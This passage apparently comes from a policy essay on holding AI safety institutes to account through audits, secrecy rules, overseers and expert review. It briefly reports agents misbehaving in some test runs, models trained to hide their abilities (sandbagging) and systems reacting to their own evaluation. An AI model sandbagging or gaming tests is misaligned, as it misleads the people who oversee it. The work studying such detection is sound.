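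AISI has published evidence of some of these kinds, mostly in single reports. Its report on the July incident records near misses and usefully gives the total number of runs, so readers can work out that agents misbehaved in about 8 per cent of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by AISI and outside colleagues, used planted faults. One team trained some of five models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. The study tested detection methods and did not measure how often AISI's routine evaluations miss something. In late 2024 the British and American institutes also published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these were not independent repeats because the two institutes cooperated. It is unclear whether any institute publishes scores for its forecasts or a regular comparison of its findings with what happened after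 release, and some of the institutes' findings remain unpublished.

A government could combine these measures into something like the Bank of England's system. The minister might set AISI a goal of finding at least 80 per cent of serious planted faults, and auditors might hire an outside team to plant them and publish the result each year. If AISI found fewer than 60 per cent, its director would have to write an open letter to the Commons science committee, which would appoint a reviewer. The threshold for a letter should be well below the goal, because with only 20 faults a competent institute could fall short of 80 per cent through bad luck. The outside team would have to change the faults every year, or AISI's testers would learn to recognise planted ones and get better only at finding those.

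## How a body that keeps secrets can be held to account

Auditors can compare an institute's findings with later events only if the institute lets them read the findings. AISI has good reasons to withhold some of them, since a full account of how testers got a chatbot to help with a nerve agent would also help a criminal. But secrecy can also hide careless tests and softened conclusions. The Blog of the APA (2026), run by the American Philosophical Association, points out that people cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they do and why. Even if an official is right that a secret is necessary, she may still have to show who gave her the authority to keep it.

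### Four reasons for secrecy

Public bodies usually give one of four reasons for withholding information. Each reason justifies withholding only part of a report, and most stop applying after a time.

| Reason | What it covers | What it leaves open | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Details that would help an attacker, such as the questions that defeat a safeguard | The fact that the safeguard failed | Until the developer repairs the model, or longer if the same method works on other models |
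| Trade secrets | How a company built its model | How dangerous the model is | As long as rivals could profit from the information |
| Protecting a test | Questions that testers plan to use again | What the test measures and how testers score it | Until the institute retires the test |
| Candid discussion | Who argued for what in a meeting | The decision and the reasons for it | A few years |

An exam board keeps its questions secret until the day of the exam and then publishes them. A testing institute could likewise publish its old tests. Officials should not use a reason for withholding part of a report to withhold all of it, for example by keeping back 60 pages because two contain a dangerous recipe. Embarrassment is not a valid reason for secrecy. A developer may lose customers if people learn that its safeguards failed, but that loss comes from the truth about its product, and a medicines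 regulator would not hide a drug's side effects to protect sales.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act makes similar distinctions, with separate exemptions for national security, commercial interests and frank advice. For most of these, officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure.

### Consent to the rules

Voters cannot approve a secret policy in advance, because asking them would reveal it. The 1999 essay *Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, addresses this problem. According to *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), Thompson called it a kind of Heisenberg uncertainty principle, after the rule in physics that measuring one property of a particle disturbs another. His solution was to make the rules for secrecy public while the contents stay secret. A legislature can openly decide what kinds of information officials may hide, for how long, and who will check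 them. Similarly, voters can approve a law that lets the police use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are today.

Pozen, an American legal scholar, describes the arrangement as a sequence in which the public first decides how much openness to give up, then lives for a time without knowing whether it approves of what officials are doing, and later judges the results. He considers such secrecy respectably democratic if officials follow the rules and someone reviews their conduct afterwards. Without that review, the public never learns how officials used the permission it gave them.

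Thompson also claimed that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the case against it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds it unclear which values he meant, and suggests that he may have relied on what citizens would agree to if asked. Her own defence of the claim is that people disagree about which government information they need, and a democracy settles such disagreements by making law. A law that lists what officials must disclose also settles what they may withhold, so the same decision creates both the right to know and the permission to keep secrets.

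Mokrosinska's example is a 2013 case in which Serbia's intelligence agency had refused to give records to a campaign group in Belgrade, although the country's information commissioner had ordered it to. The European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal violated the group's right to receive information. In her reading, the judges let Serbia's own law define how far that right extended.

Her version is safer than an appeal to what citizens would have wanted, because the official who makes that guess is often the one who benefits from the secret. But it requires an actual law, and AISI has no statute of its own. Freedom of information law covers it because it is part of a government department, so Parliament has at least approved the general exemptions. Parliament has never decided which test results AISI must publish, how long it may hold back the others, or who should read them in the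 meantime. *Secret Law* (2018), an American law journal article about legal rules that governments conceal, proposes the principle "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". A testing institute could follow it by publishing an exact list of what it withholds and why.

### Secrets that nobody suspects

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called a secret shallow if the people it is kept from know that it exists, and deep if they don't. An employee who hears that her boss held a private meeting about her work can ask what was said, complain or look for another job. She can't respond in any of these ways if she has no idea that the meeting took place. Pozen applied the distinction to governments, where a secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. He therefore measures depth by how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how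 soon they know it.

The sorts of people who know a secret matter because a small group with similar jobs may never hear an objection. Pozen imagines a plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the public still knows nothing, but people whose job is to enforce the law can object. An institute that shared an alarming result only with the model's developer and a friendly minister would be keeping a deeper secret than one that also told an opposition politician and a university scientist.

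Pozen argues that the public can consent to shallow secrets but not to deep ones. Letting officials pursue policies that nobody else could ever discover or influence would be "like a vote to give up the right to vote". Officials who keep a deep secret also have little basis for believing the public would approve, since any attempt to find out would make the secret shallower.

A British official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and from 2023 to 2025 a court order obtained by the government stopped the press from reporting the leak. The order also banned anyone from revealing its existence. Ministers had a serious reason for secrecy, because the Taliban might have used the list to find people. But most members of Parliament could not question the government's response, or the secret resettlement scheme that followed, because they did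 not know about either.

A secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it. Everyone knows that AISI withholds some findings, so all of its secrets are shallow when described that broadly. But if AISI learned that one company's chemical weapons filter had failed and told only that company, a member of Parliament would have no reason to ask about the filter, and a general statement that "some results are sensitive" would do little to help her.

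### Whether the overseer can be trusted

One remedy is to have an institution read the secrets on the public's behalf, though the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that any can do this reliably. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that legislators and judges lack both the relevant information and the means to judge how much harm releasing it would cause. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his remark that the executive has a "stranglehold over the flow of national security information".

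He also considered whether a court or a panel of experts could decide what the American president must share with Congress. Sagar's own summary of that chapter gives three objections:

1. The panel would need deep political knowledge. It would have to tell whether a president was hiding wrongdoing or merely keeping a delicate diplomatic move from a talkative congressman.
2. It could not weigh costs and benefits neutrally. A member who cared most about public participation would reach different answers from one who cared most about security.
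3. Its decisions would matter politically, so politicians would try to capture it. Citizens could not tell whether they had succeeded, because the panel would do its work in secret.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed surveillance programmes that a secret American court had approved, and critics then attacked the court as well as the agency. Pozen had earlier judged the court more favourably because, although it approved nearly every request, it often made officials revise a request first, and the prospect of review forced them to justify what they wanted. A court may have a high approval rate because it is strict and officials prepare for it, or because it is weak and agrees to everything.

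Sagar trusted whistleblowers more, according to the *New Statesman* (2013), because he thought institutions could not be relied on to check the overseers. Whistleblowers can reveal what every official overseer has missed or hidden. But their disclosures are often illegal, and Pozen considers leaks too unreliable, partial and late to replace proper rules. The CIA's secret prisons had existed for perhaps four years before the *Washington Post* reported them in 2005. A British tester who gave a newspaper a dangerous finding might break the Official Secrets Act, and would have to decide alone what was safe to print.

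Sagar's first objection has less force against an overseer of AI tests, because a reviewer can put the same questions to the same model and see whether it gives the dangerous answer, without needing to know a president's motives. His second objection still applies when someone must decide whether publication would do more harm than good. Overseers can also be captured, but several with different loyalties are harder to capture than one. A minister might win over a committee chair from her own party but would find it harder to win over an opposition member, an auditor and a foreign scientist as well.

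### Who may look inside

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, who may read highly classified material. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They can question the heads of the intelligence agencies in private. But ministers can refuse to disclose some sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work. The report must state that passages have been removed, and asterisks usually mark the gaps, so readers know that something is missing and can usually see where.

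The prime minister also has some influence over when the committee's reports are published. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and it came out the following July. The committee did not learn of the Afghan leak until the court order ended, although its members could lawfully have read papers more sensitive than those about the leak.

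The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, plus other security work that it and the prime minister agree to list in a memorandum. They wrote the original list before AISI existed, so the committee can examine AISI only if they have since added it. In 2025 the committee complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees. AISI now belongs to the same department.

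American departments have inspectors general, internal investigators with wide access to files who report to the head of the department and to Congress. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether anyone had altered a CAISI result. However, the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

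Overseers also need help from people who understand the subject. American law lets the president limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Under George W. Bush, the White House often stopped the leaders from discussing these briefings even with their own security-cleared staff. Pozen reports that the briefings led to little resistance. A politician is in much the same position if they hear about a complicated AI evaluation for an hour and may not discuss it with a scientist afterwards.

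Outside reviewers can supply the expertise if they agree to keep what they read confidential. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior lawyer, reads secret material and writes public reports on whether the laws work fairly. The government must lay his annual reports before Parliament. His conclusions carry weight partly because he has a professional reputation outside government. The arrangement would be weaker if an institute chose its own reviewer and decided whether to publish the findings.

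A citizen can also start an inquiry. If AISI refuses a freedom of information request, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can usually read the withheld papers and order their release. But a request has to describe what the person is looking for, which makes it a poor tool against secrets that nobody suspects, as Pozen says of the equivalent American law.

### What delayed publication did to the Federal Reserve

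Officials often object that people will stop speaking freely if the public can later read what they said. A surprise at the Federal Reserve allowed researchers to test this. Since the 1970s, staff writing the minutes for the committee that sets American interest rates had recorded its meetings. Members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the bank's secrecy, was pressing the bank, most members discovered that the archives held a nearly complete transcript of every meeting.

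The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after it. They examined the two main parts of each meeting separately: the economic discussion, in which members mostly present prepared analysis, and the policy discussion, in which they respond to the chairman's proposal.

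Greenspan was partly right. After the discovery, members asked 29 per cent fewer questions in the policy discussion and made 16 per cent fewer separate statements, but used 30 per cent more words in total, so they were giving longer speeches and conversing less. They also cited 45 per cent more numbers in the policy discussion and 53 per cent more in the economic discussion.

These figures do not prove that the prospect of publication caused the change. Economics was becoming more technical, and after 1993 staff lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in editing should affect everyone about equally.

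Newer members did change more. In the economic discussion, they increased their use of figures and their range of topics relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the bank, which suggests they were preparing more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no sign of this pattern.

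To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence. They used a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages, scoring members by how well the topics they raised predicted what colleagues discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity, but they do not claim that interest rate decisions improved. Their measure also tracks topics rather than the quality of ideas, so it would not show whether a newcomer who influenced the discussion had kept a useful doubt to herself.

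The effects appeared even though outsiders would not read what was said for five years, so a delay alone does not preserve candour. The Bank of England chose a more selective rule. Its monetary policy committee spent one day in free debate and another reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank decided to publish transcripts of the statements after eight years and keep the debate private. A testing institute could likewise let staff argue privately about an ambiguous result, but require each senior reviewer to write down a final judgement for later release.

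### What AI institutes publish

In an early description of its approach, published in February 2024, AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It would publish only some results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. The description covers three of the four reasons in general terms but sets no time limits.

AISI publishes research papers, testing software, and reports on particular models, such as its findings on Mythos. In May 2024 it reported that the safeguards of several leading models were highly vulnerable to simple attacks, but it identified the models only by colours. Readers learned about the industry as a whole, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots could not tell which company had done worse. Withholding the names did not keep any dangerous detail secret. It may have protected AISI's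 access to the models, which is a practical motive but not one of the four reasons.

Some of AISI's findings go only to developers or government agencies. Ministers can delay or change a report before it leaves the department. Developers' influence is hard to judge because much of their access agreements with AISI is not public. A company might reasonably have the right to check a draft for trade secrets, but readers would want to know if it could also object to the conclusions or postpone publication until after a product launch.

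In September 2025, CAISI, which also depends on American developers for access to their models, published a detailed and critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and could not lose access by criticizing them. The evaluation may have been accurate, but outsiders cannot judge whether CAISI treats American companies as strictly unless they know what it found about those companies and did not publish.

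No outside body is known to regularly read either institute's unpublished findings. The National Audit Office can examine AISI's files when it assesses the institute's value for money, and the Commons science committee can ask for a private briefing. Neither has a standing duty to compare AISI's secret results with its public ones.

### One finding that cannot be published

Suppose that on 3 March AISI's testers find a series of questions that gets a widely used model to correct mistakes in a plan for making a nerve agent. The developer needs three months to fix the flaw. The minister responsible for AISI is about to announce a large investment by the same company and would prefer to avoid bad news about it that spring.

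| Mechanism | What happens to the finding | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared parliamentary committee | Members read the report and ask the minister why the model is still available | AISI may be outside the committee's remit, or nobody tells the committee |
| Inspector general (United States) | Investigators compare the testers' draft with the final version | The president dismisses the inspector general |
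| Information Commissioner | The commissioner reads the papers after a complaint | Nobody knows enough to request them |
| Confidential reviewers | Two outside scientists repeat the test and judge how serious the result is | AISI picks reviewers who are likely to agree |
| Delayed publication | AISI publishes its conclusions in June and withholds the questions | The minister keeps extending the delay |
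| Published methods | Readers know how AISI grades a weakness, but not what it found | The grading rules are public and the grade is not |

None of these would be enough alone, and most of them fail if no outsider knows the finding exists. A public register could solve that problem. Pozen describes how Swedish government departments keep an official list of their documents, including ones they may refuse to release. AISI could number every test report and, within a week, publish an entry with its date, its general subject, the reason for withholding it and the date that reason expires. The March entry might record a serious chemical weapons finding in one model, with details due by 3 June. If the minister wanted more time, an outside reviewer would have to agree, and the register would show the new date.

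Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in software, uses a similar method. It normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing within about a week that it had found a flaw, naming the product but not describing the flaw itself.

AISI might have to say less than that, because an entry that named the developer could send criminals looking for the weakness. The register could leave out the company's name until the repair, while the committee and the reviewers learned it immediately. AISI could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, which is a short code computed from its text. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so anyone who read the report in June could check that nobody had rewritten it since March. (AISI would need to add some random characters first, so that outsiders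 could not test guesses about the contents.)

In this case the minister could still ask AISI to grade the finding moderate instead of serious. The reviewers are the best protection against that, because they would have run the test themselves and would know AISI's published grading rules. If they disagreed with the grade, the register should record the disagreement, even if the reasons could not be published until June.

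A register has drawbacks. No legislature can predict everything it will want to know, and Pozen warns that very detailed reporting duties create work for the officials who write the reports and the politicians who receive them. Hundreds of trivial entries could hide an important one, so AISI would need a rule about which results were serious enough to list.

### How to tell whether private oversight works

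An overseer's assurance that all is well is weak evidence, because a captured overseer would say the same. A better test is to compare its assurances with later disclosures. In 2018 the Intelligence and Security Committee reported 232 cases in which British personnel had continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign agencies after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. Its 2005 and 2007 reports had given a much milder picture. The committee had gained more access to documents by 2018, which suggests that limited access explains much of the earlier failure. Even then, it ended its inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

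Parliament could make such comparisons routine. Five years after each secret finding, an auditor could check whether the overseers had seen it and whether their public statements at the time had been fair. The auditor would ask the same questions when a whistleblower revealed something important. The answers would show whether the overseers needed better access or, if they had known and done nothing, more power or courage.

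Overseers are also harder to evade when they choose which reports to read. Suppose AISI has 40 unpublished reports and someone has softened four of them. If AISI chooses ten for reviewers to read, it could leave out all four. Reviewers who instead pick ten at random have a 70 per cent chance of reading at least one of the four, and picking 20 raises the chance to 95 per cent.

A review guards against softened reports only if the reviewers notice the softening. Planted faults can test reviewers as well as testers. Auditors could add to the sample a few reports whose summaries are deliberately milder than the evidence, and count how many the reviewers catch. Two teams could also review the same reports separately. If they often disagreed about which summaries were fair, neither team's approval would be strong evidence of fairness.

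Finally, overseers could publish how often they asked the institute for a change and how often it made the change. A year without requests would be ambiguous, as it was with the surveillance court, so the planted summaries would still be needed. A five-year review of AISI's earliest secret findings could not begin before 2028.

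## How non-experts can check experts

Suppose a member of Parliament obtains the full, original text of a secret AISI report. The testers concluded that a model could help an amateur with 14 of 60 laboratory tasks. The developer's scientists reply that those 14 tasks were easy and that a textbook would have helped just as much. The member trained as a lawyer, so even with all the information she cannot tell who is right.

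Openness stops officials from hiding information, but it does little to help people who cannot understand what is disclosed. Most legislators, judges and voters lack the knowledge to follow most technical material, so they need some way to judge the experts without judging the science.

### Choosing between two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already asks whether a person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, with no opinion of her own that she would rely on and no time to learn the subject. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called such a person's trust in an expert blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she may still have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better, and he listed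 five kinds of evidence that could provide them.

| Sign | What a layperson can look for | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of replies | One expert answers every objection and the other does not | Practice in debating can look like knowledge |
| Agreement | Most other specialists side with one of them | They may all be repeating one source |
| Credentials | Degrees, posts and ratings from other experts | They reflect the opinions of whoever awards them |
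| Interests | One expert gains from the conclusion | A whole field may share the same bias |
| Track record | One expert's earlier answers turned out to be right | Often nobody has kept a record |

The member of Parliament cannot check most of the testers' premises. But she can notice that the testers answered each of the developer's objections, while the developer left several of theirs unanswered. The best explanation may be that the testers know more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide to expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

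Interests are often the easiest sign to check. Goldman cited research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the studies that non-profit bodies sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies sponsored. (Companies may also choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. He argued that a layperson can check them even if she could not have answered the past questions herself, because a claim can be beyond her at one time and obvious at another. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a patient who could not have chosen the right medicine can tell that she has recovered. An expert who is repeatedly right about such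 things probably knows something, and she can then vouch for others she has trained. Published forecasts would therefore help a parliament judge an institute whose tests it cannot follow. The method fails when the answer comes after the decision or never comes.

### When agreement adds nothing

Counting experts seems an obvious way to settle a dispute, but it works only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

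[P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | false)]

The left-hand bracket measures the strength of X's opinion as evidence, and the right-hand bracket measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true of a follower who always agrees with X, and of someone who agrees 40 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the truth.

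To see how much independence matters, suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Expert X says a drug is safe 80 per cent of the time when it is safe and 20 per cent of the time when it is unsafe. She says this one is safe.

| How Y reaches the same opinion | Chance that Y agrees if X is right | Chance that Y agrees if X is wrong | Odds that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no Y | – | – | 4 to 1 |
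| Y repeats whatever X believes | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 |
| Y agrees at random, 40 per cent of the time | 40% | 40% | 4 to 1 |
| Y reads X's reasoning and looks for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 |
| Y runs a separate trial, as accurate as X's | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 |

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If X and five followers call the drug safe, and two experts with separate trials of the same accuracy call it unsafe, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is unsafe.

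Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do provide evidence in at least one kind of case. If they carefully compared several experts before choosing expert X, their choice suggests that X is reliable, and a layperson who knew little about X learns something from it. But this is evidence about X, and a thousand more followers who joined because the others had would add very little to it.

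The same reasoning applies to AI evaluation institutes. If three of them run the same software with the same questions and all find a model safe, the member of Parliament has little more evidence than if only one had tested it. She would learn more from one team that designed its own tests.

### Institutions that use these signs

Science relies on replication, in which a new team repeats a study and collects fresh data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. While 97 per cent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, only 36 per cent of the repeats did. Even a reader who knew no psychology could see from this that publication in a good journal was weaker evidence that a finding was reliable than it had seemed. A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong, because the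 repeat may have failed by chance or because conditions differed.

A government can also ask rival teams to interpret the same evidence. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, called Team B, examine its intelligence on Soviet forces alongside its own analysts. The outsiders, most already suspicious of Soviet intentions, reached much more alarming conclusions, and several of their estimates later proved far too high. Rival teams show a minister that experts disagree, but the person who chooses a team's members can largely determine its conclusions.

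Public advisory committees let outsiders watch specialists question an agency's evidence. In November 2020 a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of its 11 members voted that the main favourable trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. Patients could see that the approval was controversial without understanding the statistics. The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote gave journalists and Congress a reason to investigate.

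The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk complains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that scientists tend to argue in private and then present a united front. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, American officials were unanimous in public in advising against masks, although scientists were still debating the evidence. She thinks this made people distrust the advice when it changed in April 2020. She accepts that visible disagreement may reduce trust in scientists somewhat, but says it also shows people the limits of the disagreement. In a dispute over vaccines, for example, people can see that neither side calls them hugely dangerous.

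Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the "science court", which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s. In his version, scientists with opposing views would argue before a panel of scientist judges, who would rule only on the facts. President Ford set up a task force to study the idea, and in 1976 Minnesota tried to use such a court in a dispute over a power line across farmland. The farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024).

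Pamuk replaces the scientist judges with randomly chosen citizens and gives them a policy question, because she doubts that anyone can settle the facts separately from the values. In Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, she explains that competing experts would make their cases and cross-examine each other before the citizens deliberated and recommended a policy. In Goldman's terms, her court relies mainly on the quality of the experts' replies, and cross-examination makes it harder for an expert to ignore an objection.

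A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* doubts that jurors in a science court could set aside their preconceptions, and notes that legislators could ignore the verdict. The format could also give a fringe opinion half the available time. Organisers could reduce that problem by telling jurors how many specialists hold each view and how independently they reached it. Nobody knows how well a science court would work. The proposed federal court was never set up, and the nearest current example is a mock trial that University of Minnesota students have held before local volunteers since 2018, according to Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*.

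A parliament can instead hire people who understand both sides. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 under a board split equally between the two parties, so that neither could easily dismiss its reports as partisan. The Office brought in outside specialists and explained technical disputes to members. Congress defunded it in 1995, after a change of majority. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology still exists, though it mostly writes short briefings. Such staff could tell the member of Parliament whether AISI's 14 tasks were really easy. She would still have to trust them, but their jobs do not depend on the developer or the minister.

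### When the checker depends on the checked

All these methods rely on some experts being independent of the company in question. Capture undermines that independence, often without bribery. A regulator that gets its information from a company may come to see risks as the company describes them, and staff who trained in the industry may share its habits of thought. The revolving door and the need for a company's permission, both of which affect AISI, add a motive to avoid offending the company. In each case the regulator becomes more like the follower in Goldman's formula, and its agreement with the company is weaker evidence that the company is right.

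The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. One of the new airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

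The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in March 2017, lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks. This makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could hardly employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. World of Aviation reports that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees. But the employees who do the checks still depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

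Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX and collected about 600,000 pages of records. In their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" that they attributed to regulatory capture. According to Business Jet Traveler, they documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on safety information. One had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not tell the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. No rule required Boeing to report the result.

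The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangement did not ensure that the employees doing the checks were adequately independent. These failures could have happened without anyone at the agency favouring Boeing. An honest regulator with the same 47 people and information might also have missed the danger.

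Experts also disagreed about whether a stricter procedure would have helped. The FAA had treated the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design, which exempted it from some modern requirements. The transport secretary appointed a special committee, whose experts said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The FAA had delegated checks for decades while keeping an excellent safety record, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. But the crashes show that delegation offers little protection when a company is under pressure to withhold bad news.

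### Safeguards against capture

Embarrassment evidently did not deter Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Small fines may not deter it either. Boeing paid $12 million over earlier safety and quality failures in a settlement that took effect in 2016, but it had made more than $80 billion in gross profits during roughly the period when most of those failures occurred.

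In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and to fine companies that interfere with them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 found that reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still punish them through salaries and layoff rankings. The inspector general still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on new technology in old designs.

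The best evidence that safeguards can work comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a system in which each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in the experiment, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut pollution.

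The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than assessing an aircraft or an AI model. But the method would be easy to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign evaluators by lottery, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. This would remove an evaluator's financial reason to please a developer, though a law would still be needed to guarantee evaluators access.

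### Rost's ratings of AI oversight

Even an independent checker may not understand an advanced AI model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the kind of opacity changes as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, and that disclosure resolves only some kinds.

| Kind of opacity | Source of the difficulty | Rost's example | Whether disclosure is enough |
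|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps an understandable method secret | Software that predicts reoffending for American courts | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have too much material | More than 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical committees turn words such as "fairness" into standards | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | No reliable way of measuring exists | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
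| Adversarial | The system reacts to the evaluation itself | AISI's tests | No |
| Self-referential | The same organisation sets, runs and interprets the checks | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost then rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory. Legitimacy here means that the people an arrangement binds could accept the reasons for its decisions, and accountability means Bovens's three steps. Corrigibility means that an outside body can correct or stop the AI system. Non-domination, in Pettit's sense, means that people can contest decisions that affect them. Subsidiarity means that the right level of government decides, and resilience means that the arrangement could survive a failure.

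| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Medical devices (US) | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
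| AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

AISI fails on corrigibility because it cannot require a developer to change or withhold a model. Rost considers its legitimacy strained because no legislation created it and its mandate moved away from social harms. Rost also considers it strained on non-domination, because developers can withdraw their cooperation, and on resilience, because nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Rost rates it adequate on subsidiarity because of international cooperation, and on accountability because it publishes reports, provides free testing software and is scrutinised by a parliamentary committee.

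The accountability rating looks too favorable after the July 2026 incident, in which AISI largely judged itself. Under Rost's own criteria, an arrangement is strained if one of Bovens's steps is substantially impaired.

In Rost's ratings, legitimacy and non-domination are under strain almost everywhere, while corrigibility and resilience depend more on good design. Rost's explanation is that people must understand a system to accept or contest its decisions, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding it. If this is right, a legislature could fix AISI's worst rating with a law, but a law alone could not make AISI's findings understandable to voters.

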